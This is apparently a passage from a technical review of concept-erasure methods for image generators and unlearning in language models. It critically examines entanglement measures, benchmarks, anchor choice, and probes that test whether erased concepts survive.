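Co-Erasing, an earlier method, lost more than half of the cameras, while TICoE kept nearly all of them. This is good evidence that using pictures for removal need not damage neighbouring concepts. The evidence that TICoE handles descriptions is weaker. In one example, it removed the weapon from pictures of "a futuristic plasma rifle" when methods that use only words did not, but "rifle" names a kind of gun rather than describing one. The sample phrases for churches all contain the word "church", as does the prompt for the reference pictures, so "a building with a steeple where a congregation meets" might lie outside the region that the phrases span.

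*VisualErase* relies less on words and trains on pairs of pictures, one with the target and one from which an editing program has removed it. For Van Gogh's style, the researchers made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures. For Taylor Swift, they replaced her face in 50 pictures and left the pose, clothes and background unchanged.

Let z be the original picture in the generator's internal numbers and z′ the edited one. The method adds random noise n to the original to get x = αz + σn, where α and σ depend on how much noise the step uses. It then trains the generator to predict the noise as

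(x − αz′) / σ

Subtracting that noise from x leaves the edited picture, so a half-finished Van Gogh turns into a realistic scene with the same layout. The method trains this response with both the original prompt and an empty one. Since the empty prompt doesn't include the target's name, the change can't depend entirely on that name.

With ordinary prompts, recognition of Van Gogh's style fell from 76 per cent to zero, and recognition of Taylor Swift's face fell from 100 per cent to zero. With ESD, the rates fell to 2 and 38 per cent. In harder tests designed to bring back the style or the face, the method kept the rate at or below 8 per cent. These results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the main comparisons measure general image quality without checking other painters or similar-looking singers. The method could have damaged both, since it changes how the generator treats a certain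 look regardless of the prompt.

Edited pairs work well for associated contexts because each pair shows what should stay. To remove horses, a developer could include pictures of racetracks and keep the track, the crowd and the jockey in the edited versions, though someone would still have to decide what replaces the horse under the jockey.

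## Distinct concepts that overlap inside the model

A method that removes horses from a model should also work on prompts that imply a horse without naming one, such as prompts about jockeys, and it should leave donkeys intact. Wang and colleagues argue that no method can do both perfectly if the model represents horses and donkeys in overlapping ways. They support this with a measure of the overlap, a theorem and tests of thirteen methods. The tests show that the two aims conflict. But the theorem proves less than it appears to, and much of the overlap they measured is between horses and particular kinds of horse.

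### Measuring the overlap

For every prompt, a generator's cross-attention layers produce a large set of activations. Wang and colleagues take one layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion v1.4, halfway through the fifty denoising steps, and average its output into one vector per prompt. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures contain that concept. They thicken each region by adding every point within a distance ρ of it, and define the entanglement coefficient as

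κ = volume of the target's region shared with other concepts / volume of the target's whole region

If κ is 0, the target shares nothing with other concepts, and if κ is 1, it shares everything.

The paper estimates κ from samples because these volumes are impractical to compute. It uses 50 prompts per concept, written from the same templates with only the word changed. Of ten candidates, it keeps as neighbours those whose average vector is close to the target's. The estimate for "horse" is the share of the 50 horse vectors that lie near at least one neighbour's vector. "Near" means no further apart than two horse vectors typically are. The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

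That standard is easy to meet, because two horse prompts may differ a great deal in their scenery. A horse in a field could easily be closer to a donkey in the same field than to a horse on a beach. A κ of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that the model confuses 81 per cent of its horses with other animals.

### The bound, worked for horses

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. One is smoothness: when a prompt's activation moves, the probability that its picture shows a horse changes by at most L times the distance moved. The other is that erasing horses moves every horse activation by at least some minimum distance. Suppose that after a removal no prompt produces a horse with a probability above ε. The proof then has three steps:

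1. A prompt that always produced a horse now does so with a probability of at most ε. By the smoothness assumption, its activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the overlap, and their activations move at least as far.
3. If γ is the average movement that a developer will tolerate for other concepts' prompts, then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

To estimate L, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in the unaltered model and found that 0.174 was large enough for every pair. If the developer accepts horses in 5 per cent of pictures, each horse activation must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. With κ at 0.81, γ must be at least 4.4. The same calculation gives a minimum γ of 1.5 for castles. If the developer accepted horses in half of all pictures, the minimum γ for horses would fall to 2.3.

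TRUST, one of the methods tested, moved activations for horses by 15.8 on average, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1. So the edit spread mainly to similar animals.

### Gaps in the proof

The main problem is in step 2, which requires the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap, while κ is the share of the horse region that does. A small lake can lie 81 per cent inside a national park without covering 81 per cent of the park. Wang and colleagues connect the two shares with an extra assumption in an appendix, but it is implausible for their own list of 65 concepts. "Horse" has seven neighbours on that list. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, they would make up only 7/64, or 11 per cent, of the prompts for other concepts. The minimum for γ would then be 0.6 instead of 4.4. An average over neighbours alone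 would be more relevant, but it would require the share of donkey prompts that lie near horses, which the study doesn't report.

Step 2 also says that activations in the overlap move as far as those of horses. The proof extends the minimum movement from horse activations to everything within ρ of them "by continuity", but a continuous movement can shrink to zero with distance. Under the smoothness assumption, the activation of a donkey prompt that never produces a horse must be at least 1/L from that of any prompt that always does, which is also the minimum distance that complete erasure has to move horse activations. A system that replaced every prompt that would produce a horse with the matching donkey prompt, and left all other prompts alone, would never draw a horse or change a donkey prompt. Perhaps nobody can build such a system, but the two main assumptions don't rule it out.

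Even if the bound holds, it applies to how far activations move, not to how often the model fails to draw a donkey. Under the smoothness assumption, a small movement can't change a picture much, but a large movement might not change it much either. When Wang and colleagues erased "dog", ESD moved the neighbours' activations by 235 on average and STEREO by 257 (these figures are much larger than the earlier ones because they come from another layer, without averaging). The model still drew the neighbours 93.5 per cent as reliably as before after ESD, but only 1.8 per cent as reliably after STEREO. With castles, ESD moved the neighbours' activations further than STEREO did, but preserved far more of the neighbours.

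### Fitting L

To test the bound, Wang and colleagues take the movement that STEREO caused for each target and calculate the L that would make the bound exact. Some value of L will fit any single measurement, so the test is whether all five targets give the same value. The values are close, ranging from 0.0032 to 0.0035, which means the neighbours' movement was roughly proportional to κ.

However, these κ values come from the middle layer and the movements from a later one, while the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. Wang and colleagues also report κ for the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats. With those values, L ranges from 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles, so the agreement disappears.

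κ also depends on the denoising step. For castles, it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. If Wang and colleagues had chosen step 10, castles would have looked as entangled as cats do at step 25, and the fitted L for castles would have been about three times the others. They reply that their claims depend only on how the concepts rank, which changes little between steps. But even a stable ranking isn't enough for a developer to predict how much damage erasing castles would do.

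### Thirteen methods and the jockey prompts

The experiments are informative even without the theorem. They include prompts that leave out the target's name and use only words that often accompany it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". The table shows results for eight of the thirteen methods, averaged over the five targets. The last column compares how often a classifier recognized the neighbours before and after removal.

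| Method | Target gone when named (%) | Target still appears when only implied (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

(STEREO's results for the individual targets average 98.5 in the first column, so the published 99.8 is probably a slip.)

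None of the thirteen methods removed the target from more than 90 per cent of pictures while keeping more than 80 per cent of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, with 94.2 and 76.4 per cent. The thresholds are arbitrary, and TRUST would pass if the second were 75 per cent. But the conflict between removing the target and keeping its neighbours doesn't depend on them, because every method that kept more than 80 per cent of the neighbours left the target in 17 to 20 per cent of the pictures whose prompts named it.

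Some methods did pass both thresholds on single targets. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embedding each time the generator runs, removed 98.0 per cent of castles and kept 98.2 per cent of their neighbours. AdvUnlearn also passed on castles, and ESD passed on snakes, one of five targets that Wang and colleagues added later. Castles and snakes had the two lowest values of κ at the chosen layer and step.

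When prompts only implied a horse, the unaltered model drew one 75.5 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 38.5 per cent after SEOT, 33.5 after ESD, 23.0 after AdvUnlearn and 7.5 after STEREO. But STEREO damaged almost everything when the target was "horse". The model drew unrelated things, such as cacti, jellyfish and melons, only 27 per cent as reliably as before, whereas with the other four targets STEREO kept between 64 and 96 per cent of unrelated things. Some of the donkeys may therefore have disappeared because of this general damage rather than because they resemble horses. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the jockey and the racetrack remained after the horse had gone.

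For seven methods, Wang and colleagues publish separate results for each of the five targets. Three methods, STEREO, AdvUnlearn and SAeUron (which they couldn't test on castles), kept fewer neighbours as κ rose. From castles to dogs, the share kept fell from 32.0 to 1.8 per cent with STEREO and from 83.1 to 63.1 per cent with AdvUnlearn. The other four methods show no steady decline, and ESD kept the most neighbours for dogs, the most entangled target. Across the five later targets, κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, while the share of neighbours kept, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent.

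### Puppies and mares as neighbours

Whether the last column of that table measures damage depends on what the neighbours are.

| Target | Neighbours that the model should keep | Kinds of the target among them | κ | Kept after STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| bear | grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub, koala | 4 of 5 | 0.82 | 13.8 |
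| horse | pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| cat | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| castle | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 of 6 | 0.27 | 32.0 |

The neighbouring concepts that Wang and colleagues test for "dog", such as puppies and labradors, are all kinds of dog. Saha and colleagues' benchmark would score the same pictures the opposite way, because it requires the removal of everything beneath the target in a tree of concepts. After STEREO, the model had lost 98 per cent of its ability to draw the neighbouring concepts. Wang and colleagues count this as the worst damage in their study, but under Saha and colleagues' rule it is an almost perfect removal. Wang and colleagues praise ESD's 93.5 per cent as good preservation, but under Saha and colleagues' rule it would be a severe failure to remove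 the concept.

The two scorings also lead to different conclusions about newer generators. When ESD removed "dog" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the larger SDXL and FLUX, which has a different architecture, prompts with that word produced no dog in 75 to 78 per cent of pictures in all three models. The share of breeds and puppies that survived was 93.5 per cent in v1.4, 77.1 per cent in SDXL and 35.6 per cent in FLUX. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in newer models, but someone who wanted no dogs at all would conclude that ESD works better on them.

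In the table, κ is higher and STEREO keeps less when a larger proportion of the target's neighbours are kinds of that target. Wang and colleagues interpret this as damage growing with entanglement. It could equally mean that STEREO removes kinds of the target, as the request requires, and that some lists contain more of them. Five targets are too few to distinguish these explanations. The later targets don't show the same link, since κ for snakes is only 0.37 although all seven neighbours are snakes. But they provide little evidence about damage to other concepts, because all the neighbours listed for snakes, fish and trees are themselves snakes, fish or trees.

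### How much of the overlap comes from kinds of horse?

The κ of 0.81 for "horse" comes entirely from two of its seven neighbours, mares and ponies, which are both kinds of horse. Mares alone give 0.78.

Donkeys alone give 0.41, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. Wang and colleagues don't report a combined figure, but it must lie between 0.41 and 0.81, depending on how often the three are close to the same horse vectors. This puts the minimum for γ in the worked example between 2.2 and 4.4. Horses overlap with animals that aren't horses, but perhaps only half as much as the published κ indicates. For dogs, even a rough estimate is impossible, because foxes, coyotes and jackals were candidates but none was close enough to count as a neighbour.

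The definition of κ makes this problem unavoidable. A concept's region contains the activations of every prompt whose picture shows that concept. A picture of a mare shows a horse, so the mare region lies inside the horse region. If "animal" were among the other concepts, κ for "horse" would be 1, because every picture of a horse shows an animal. The theorem would then imply that removing horses must change the output for some animal prompts. That is true, and the change is correct, because a model that has lost horses should stop drawing them when someone asks for an animal.

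The results for cats show how much depends on the scoring. AdvUnlearn removed every cat, whether the prompt named it or only implied it, and kept 72.4 per cent of the neighbours on average. If no kittens survived, it kept about 90 per cent of the lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs, an excellent result. If all the kittens survived, it kept only about 65 per cent of those wild cats, and the model could still generate cats in the form of kittens. Wang and colleagues publish only the average, which doesn't show which happened. STEREO kept at most 35 per cent of the wild cats, even if it removed every kitten, so it harmed concepts that everyone would want to keep.

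### EraseBench

In EraseBench, a benchmark by Amara and colleagues, a model that has lost "cat" should also lose kinds of cat, such as "kitten" and "tabby", but keep "tiger" and "cheetah". Wang and colleagues agree about "tiger" and "cheetah" but want the model to keep "kitten" as well. The table gives EraseBench's results for ten sets of visually similar concepts, as the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognized what the prompt named.

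| Method | Erased word | Synonyms and kinds, which should go | Similar things, which should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

The trade-off remains when kinds count as things to remove. Unified Concept Editing hardly affected similar things but left most of the synonyms and kinds in place, while the other methods reduced recognition of similar things by about 20 points. These results support Wang and colleagues' main claim better than their own neighbour lists do.

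However, more thorough removal doesn't always do more damage to similar concepts. Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts, removed far more synonyms and kinds of the erased concept than ESD did, with no more damage to similar things. But when it erased a painter's style, recognition of similar painters' styles fell from 69.0 to 22.8 per cent, even though Receler left more paraphrases of the erased style intact than MACE did.

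EraseBench also tests things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. When Receler removed one member of such a pair, recognition of the other fell from 88.5 to 57.5 per cent, while with Unified Concept Editing it fell only to 86.1. This suggests that damage may also spread between things that are often paired in text. The same kind of association lets "jockey" produce a horse. Visual similarity could still play a part, since the sun and the moon are both round and bright.

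An average over a fixed list of items depends on someone else's decision about which concepts should be removed. If benchmarks published separate results for every item, a developer could decide whether mares and kittens should be removed and then calculate a score based on that decision.

### How the anchor shapes the boundary

Damage to other concepts depends on the choice of anchor as well as on overlap in the original model. The redirection objective moves the target toward the anchor, and different anchors shift the other concepts by different amounts.

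The simple linear edit shows why. The anchor doesn't affect each word's share of the change, which depends only on its cosine with "horse", but it determines the size of the change. If two embeddings have length one and a cosine of s, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2s)

If the layer preserves distances, an anchor such as "donkey", with a cosine of 0.8, would require a change of 0.63. An unrelated anchor with a cosine of 0, perhaps "teapot", would require 1.41, so every other word would move 2.2 times as far as with "donkey". "Steed", with a cosine of 0.9, would require only 0.45, but the model would still draw horses.

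Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten targets, changing only the anchor. The table shows by what percentage the model's response to each group of concepts fell.

| Type of anchor | Examples for "cat" | Target | Neighbours | Wide range of other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlaps with the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| looks like the target | tiger, lynx | 10.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
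| general word or empty prompt | animal | 12.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| sibling | raccoon, wolf, rabbit | 15.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A sibling anchor is something in the same wider category as the target that lacks the target's defining features. Unrelated anchors suppressed the target most, but they did about twice as much damage to neighbours as sibling anchors did. Siblings had a moderate advantage when suppression was measured against damage, with 6.8 points of suppression for each point of damage to neighbours, compared with 5.6 for unrelated anchors and 3.1 for overlapping ones. Siblings have a clearer lead on Zhang and colleagues' own score, because it doesn't count suppression beyond a set threshold.

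Their method, SELECT, prompts a language model for siblings of the target and discards those strongly associated with the same contexts. The anchor, the concept to which the target is redirected, is the remaining sibling that fits most naturally into ordinary sentences about the target. The best of the others go into the retain set of nearby concepts to protect. SELECT's instructions exclude synonyms, wider categories and subtypes, so "kitten" can be neither an anchor for "cat" nor a neighbour to protect. This exclusion agrees with EraseBench but conflicts with Wang and colleagues' lists.

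Classifying an anchor as a sibling or a lookalike still depends on judgement. In their experiment with five types of anchor, Zhang and colleagues list poodles and beagles as siblings of the corgi, and the dachshund as something that looks like one. But in their main experiment, SELECT chooses "dachshund" as the sibling anchor for "corgi", and the model then generates no recognizable corgis.

### Dogs and corgis

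Some targets depend more on the anchor than others. Zhang and colleagues copied 16 cross-attention layers, one at a time, from an edited model into the original and measured how much each copy weakened the target. For an average object, the effect was spread as widely as if about ten layers had contributed equally, compared with fewer than four for an average celebrity. Among 100 objects, those with more widely spread effects tended to survive better across different anchors, though the correlation was only 0.40.

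The word "dog" has a widely spread effect, while the effect of "corgi" is concentrated. When Zhang and colleagues erased "dog" using the fixed anchor "ground", the model still drew dogs in 74.5 per cent of pictures. When they erased "corgi" with the same anchor, it drew corgis in only 8.0 per cent. A likely reason is that dogs vary much more in appearance than corgis do. With SELECT, which redirected dogs to cats, the figure for dogs fell to 3.0 per cent. The change of anchor may not explain the whole drop, because SELECT's retain set contained similar animals, while the fixed anchor's contained unrelated things such as bananas and backpacks.

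For "corgi", the retain set contains other breeds, such as poodles and beagles, which should be kept under any theory of concepts. For "dog", it contains wolves, raccoons, lions, tigers and zebras. The test of related wording used only "domestic dog", "canine" and "pet dog", so the 3.0 per cent figure doesn't show whether the model could still draw a labrador when asked for one by name.

### Choosing an anchor during training

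*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also compares anchors, using 25 things an image classifier can recognize, in five groups such as dog breeds and vehicles. Erasing one of them mostly harmed others in its group, and removing A could affect B more than removing B affected A. Two things the original model already drew badly, oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), got worse whichever concept was removed.

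For one target in each group, the researchers tried seven anchors: a synonym, two close relatives, a wider category, two unrelated things and an empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but also removed the least of the target. Among the anchors that worked, close relatives preserved other concepts best. Redirecting the English springer to the Clumber spaniel, another breed, did less harm than redirecting it to "dog", which also covers the breeds that the model should keep.

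Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, chooses the anchor as training proceeds. It searches the 100 words closest to the target, and mixtures of them, for an anchor that makes the following sum as large as possible:

|edited(target) − original(anchor)|² + λ |edited(anchor) − original(anchor)|²

The first term is large when the anchor differs from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit is harming the anchor, which favours close neighbours. The method then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the same sum, which redirects the target and repairs the neighbour, before repeating the search.

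When the researchers removed five of ten kinds of object at once, this method erased the targets in 98.1 per cent of pictures. The classifier's top answer was correct for 73.6 per cent of pictures of the other five kinds, down from 78.0 per cent before removal. On those same five kinds, the best earlier method scored 55.2 per cent and Unified Concept Editing scored 23.4 per cent. All the methods started from the same model, so any overlap among the ten kinds was the same for each. Much of the damage from earlier methods was therefore avoidable, at least for objects as different as churches and golf balls.

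### Overlap between facts in language models

Wang and colleagues suggest that a similar trade-off may affect language models, but they didn't test any. For facts, the closest counterpart to κ is gradient alignment. Kim and colleagues' experiment with invented authors suggests that this kind of overlap need not correspond to the person named in the request.

Measurements of the original model, such as κ, also can't fully predict the damage, because it depends on the training examples too. Peleg and colleagues started from the same model each time, but JensUn++ destroyed the model's knowledge of the facts closest to the Challenger disaster when it trained on direct questions alone, and preserved many of them after richer training.

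## Whether a leak shows that the concept survived

When an altered generator draws a horse for a prompt about a jockey, researchers often conclude that the concept is still in the model. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a concept is gone from a model, no expression brings back its content.
2. Some expression does bring it back.
3. So the concept is not gone.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The idea is old. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* quotes Augustine's remark that if a thing were "utterly blotted out of the mind", nobody could remember it even when reminded.

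A leak is evidence that the concept survived, but it isn't conclusive. A model without the concept might build the content from other concepts it still has, the prompt might supply the content, or the detector might give a false positive. Finding no leak is much weaker evidence that the concept was removed, because the testers may have missed the right prompt.

### Building the target from parts

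Someone who has never seen a zebra can draw a passable one after hearing that it is a horse with black and white stripes. A model that had lost the concept of a zebra but kept those of horses and stripes could do the same. Anyone who wanted the model to produce no zebras would count the picture as a leak, but it wouldn't show that the model had kept anything specific to zebras.

Models can also combine facts. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from that data. In their example, one text mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though this isn't stated in any text.

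Sometimes the user provides the missing information. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one woman's data. A user types in the woman's address and other public details about her, and the model combines them with what it has learned about similar people to reveal something about her health.

A leak is therefore stronger evidence that the concept survived when the prompt contains fewer hints about the concept. The figures in the table are invented and start from even odds that a generator still has the concept of a horse. The last column gives the probability that it still does after it draws one.

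| Prompt | Chance of a horse if the concept survived | Chance if the model never had it | Probability of survival after one horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| a jockey at the racetrack | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| an animal like a donkey, but taller, with short ears, a long mane and a hairy tail | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The jockey prompt doesn't mention hooves or a mane, so a model without the concept of a horse could hardly draw one from it. The long description produces horses more often but is much weaker evidence that the concept survived, since a model that can draw donkeys could produce a horse by following the description.

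### Blocked guidance or lost ability

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects that erasure might have on an image generator. Erasure might steer the image away from the target whenever a prompt asks for it, while leaving the model able to generate the target. Or it might make the target itself unlikely, so that the model generates something similar instead.

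To tell these apart, they erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then tried to bring them back without changing the weights. One probe adds extra random noise at every step and keeps the best of several pictures. In a second, the original model runs the first 5 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. A third, Textual Inversion, adjusts the embedding of an artificial word until the edited model draws the target. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the target. The last column gives the same percentage for unrelated things the model should still draw.

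| Method | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise | Finishing the original's picture | Textual Inversion | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD, remaining layers | 1.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| task vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
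| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

(The task vector is the subtraction method that Wu and colleagues used on facts, applied here to pictures.)

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but the probes reveal differences between them. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that Unified Concept Editing and ESD mostly block guidance toward the concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to destroying the model's ability to generate it. The pictures generated in place of the target support this conclusion. As the edit grew stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector tended to produce one replacement, while those edited with ESD produced a variety.

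However, some probes supply part of the information they are meant to test for. Textual Inversion began as a way to teach a generator a new concept, such as a user's own toy, from a few pictures. An embedding made this way can carry much information about the target, so the 71.2 per cent may overstate what Unified Concept Editing left in the model. A picture from the original model also contains a rough layout after five steps.

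The inpainting test, in which the edited model fills in a masked part of a picture, supplies even more information. After gradient ascent, the model filled the gap with little or nothing meaningful, but the classifier, which could see the rest of the picture, still recognized the target in 61.7 per cent of the completed pictures.

Random noise contains no information about churches or golf balls, which makes it a fairer probe. But keeping the best of several pictures raises the score even if the noise does nothing. The study explored seven noise levels. If a model leaks in 4.4 per cent of ordinary pictures, seven independent attempts would produce at least one leak with a probability of

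1 − (1 − 0.044)⁷ ≈ 0.27

That is more than the 21.9 per cent found with the noise probe for Unified Concept Editing. For ESD on the remaining layers, the same calculation gives only 7 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent in the test, so the noise probably did help there. In both cases the pictures are evidence that the model can still draw the target, because repeated attempts don't teach it what a church looks like.

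Comparing methods is safer than relying on any single figure, because every edited model received the same kind of help. But the three methods that best resisted Textual Inversion also did the most damage to unrelated things, and a model that draws everything badly will resist a probe even if the edit didn't specifically remove the target.

### Cat fur without a cat

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to restore erased concepts by changing a generator's activations. They compared prompts such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, and used sparse autoencoders to find 30 units that distinguished the two less after erasure than in the original model. They then added the original model's values for these units to the edited model's activations during image generation.

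This restored the target in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, according to an automatic detector. It worked in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles, characters or logos.

These results don't show that the edited models had kept the concepts, because the added values came from the original model. Those values could produce the target even without a prompt for it. The detector also gave positive results for pictures that showed cat fur but no cat.

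After Unified Concept Editing, the detector's success rate for cats was 76 per cent in the main experiment. In a later test, with the procedure fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 when the researchers used random units. Three people judged whether the pictures in a sample showed a cat in the requested scene, and 10 of 20 passed, compared with 1 of 20 with random units. The intervention had some effect, but Shi and colleagues leave open how much information the erased models retained.

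*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measures the least effort needed to make a model regenerate the target, instead of treating survival as a yes-or-no question. This is better because a model that needs only a small hint has kept more of the concept than a model that needs an almost complete description.

### A model that never had the data

The strict standard for unlearning is to match a model retrained without the target's data. If the retrained model leaks as often as the altered one, the leaks don't show that the removal failed. For example, Zhu and colleagues' classifier still labelled most boys and girls "people", even though it had never seen either.

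But a developer has to decide which data to leave out. For "horse", that could be only the pictures with that word in the caption, or every picture that shows a horse. If the developer dropped only the pictures with "horse" in the caption, the retrained model would still learn horses from pictures captioned "jockey at the racetrack" and draw them for similar prompts. The 1 per cent in the table of invented figures might then become 70 per cent, and a horse drawn for the jockey prompt would not be evidence that the removal failed.

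Bogen and colleagues find the same difficulty when a person asks for photographs of herself to be deleted. The developer could remove only those that show her alone, or also family photographs, or even those in which she is in the background. With horses, even the broadest removal would normally leave pictures of donkeys in the training data. If horses and donkeys overlap inside the model, as Wang and colleagues' entanglement bound assumes, the retrained model would still have some of what it needs to draw a horse.

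Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish a real forget set from an ideal one. For a subject q, such as Harry Potter, the real forget set contains every text x in the training data D that a sorting function φ assigns to that subject:

F_real = {x in D : φ(x) = q}

The ideal forget set adds texts outside the training data that convey the same information as one of these, such as paraphrases and logical consequences:

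F_ideal = F_real ∪ {x′ not in D : x′ is equivalent to some x in F_real}

The distinction helps a developer choose what to train against and what to test. But it doesn't affect retraining, because the added texts were never in the training data, so removing F_ideal from D leaves the same data as removing F_real.

A model that meets the retraining standard can therefore fail a test based on the ideal set. Suppose a developer deletes the only text stating that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but keeps the texts about his visit and Susan's home. A model retrained without the deleted text can still infer where he will be from the remaining texts.

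The sorting function also requires someone to have already settled the boundary between subjects. It assigns each text to one subject, so someone must have decided whether a history of cavalry is about horses or about war.

### Removing information or suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" to mean taking examples out of the training data, and "suppression" to mean making certain outputs less likely. A developer can suppress outputs by changing a trained model or by filtering what it produces. Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognize him, so the system as a whole still contains some information about him.

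Whether hiding the output is enough depends on the purpose of the removal. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. But hiding a model's output would not address a person's objection that a company trained the model on her medical records without consent.

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) separates three conditions: never having known something (or having forgotten it exactly), having forgotten it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. A leak can be evidence against the first if a retrained model wouldn't also leak. It can't show which of the other two holds, since both can produce the same answer.

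### Reading a language model's hidden states

A model can also keep information that never reaches its output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that this is possible. A language model turns its last internal state into a score v for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / Σ e^(vⱼ)

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, and so do 5, 4 and 3. A fact can therefore remain encoded in the internal state without affecting the output, if it changes the state only in a direction that raises or lowers all the scores equally. The proof establishes that this is possible, but not whether existing removal methods produce this result.

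Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix, or probe, for each layer of several altered models, using 80 per cent of the forget set. They then tested whether the probes could produce the answers in the other 20 per cent. One question was about the year in which a television presenter had hosted a stag party. After negative preference optimization, the model's output was 2004, but the probe on a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. In most tests, the probes recovered more than appeared in the models' own outputs.

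The probes may have learned some of the leaked information from their own training data. One test used 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so a random split would put questions about nearly every author in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn about an author from one question and use that to predict the answer to another. Applying the same probes to a model retrained without the authors would show how much the probes had learned this way, but the main experiments don't include that control.

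Many of the outputs also leaked the knowledge targeted for removal. After negative preference optimization on a set of news articles, the score for reciting them fell from 56.3 to 0.3, but the score for answering questions about them fell only from 63.7 to 41.3. On a measure of leakage that uses 64 sampled answers, the altered model scored 90.9 and the original 96.4. Sampling gives a model more chances to guess, but unlike probing, it doesn't involve training on the answers, so here it is better evidence that knowledge survived.

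### Lost words and lost knowledge in people

Doctors face a similar question when a patient can't name a comb. A patient with pure anomia, a difficulty in finding words, still recognizes the comb and uses it correctly. In semantic dementia, which damages the front of the temporal lobes, the knowledge itself fades, and patients have trouble with words, pictures and sounds. Patterson, Nestor and Rogers argued in 2007 that this region is a hub that combines what the senses and language contribute to a concept, though *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?* notes several objections.

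A failure to name things doesn't show which of the two conditions a patient has. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described three patients with a selective loss of such knowledge, and *Semantic dementia* notes that they also had anomia. Researchers therefore vary how they ask and how the patient answers. *Semantic Function in Mild Cognitive Impairment* infers a true loss of knowledge in its patients because they had trouble with both words and pictures, whether they answered by speaking, writing or pointing.

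In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) collected drawings that 19 patients made after hearing an animal's name. One patient's horse had a mane and a bushy tail at first. A year later the mane was gone and the tail was a single line, and after another year there was no tail. Another patient drew a duck with four legs. In an earlier study they cite, a patient who saw the same picture of an elephant four times over a year and a half called it an elephant, then a horse twice, then an animal.

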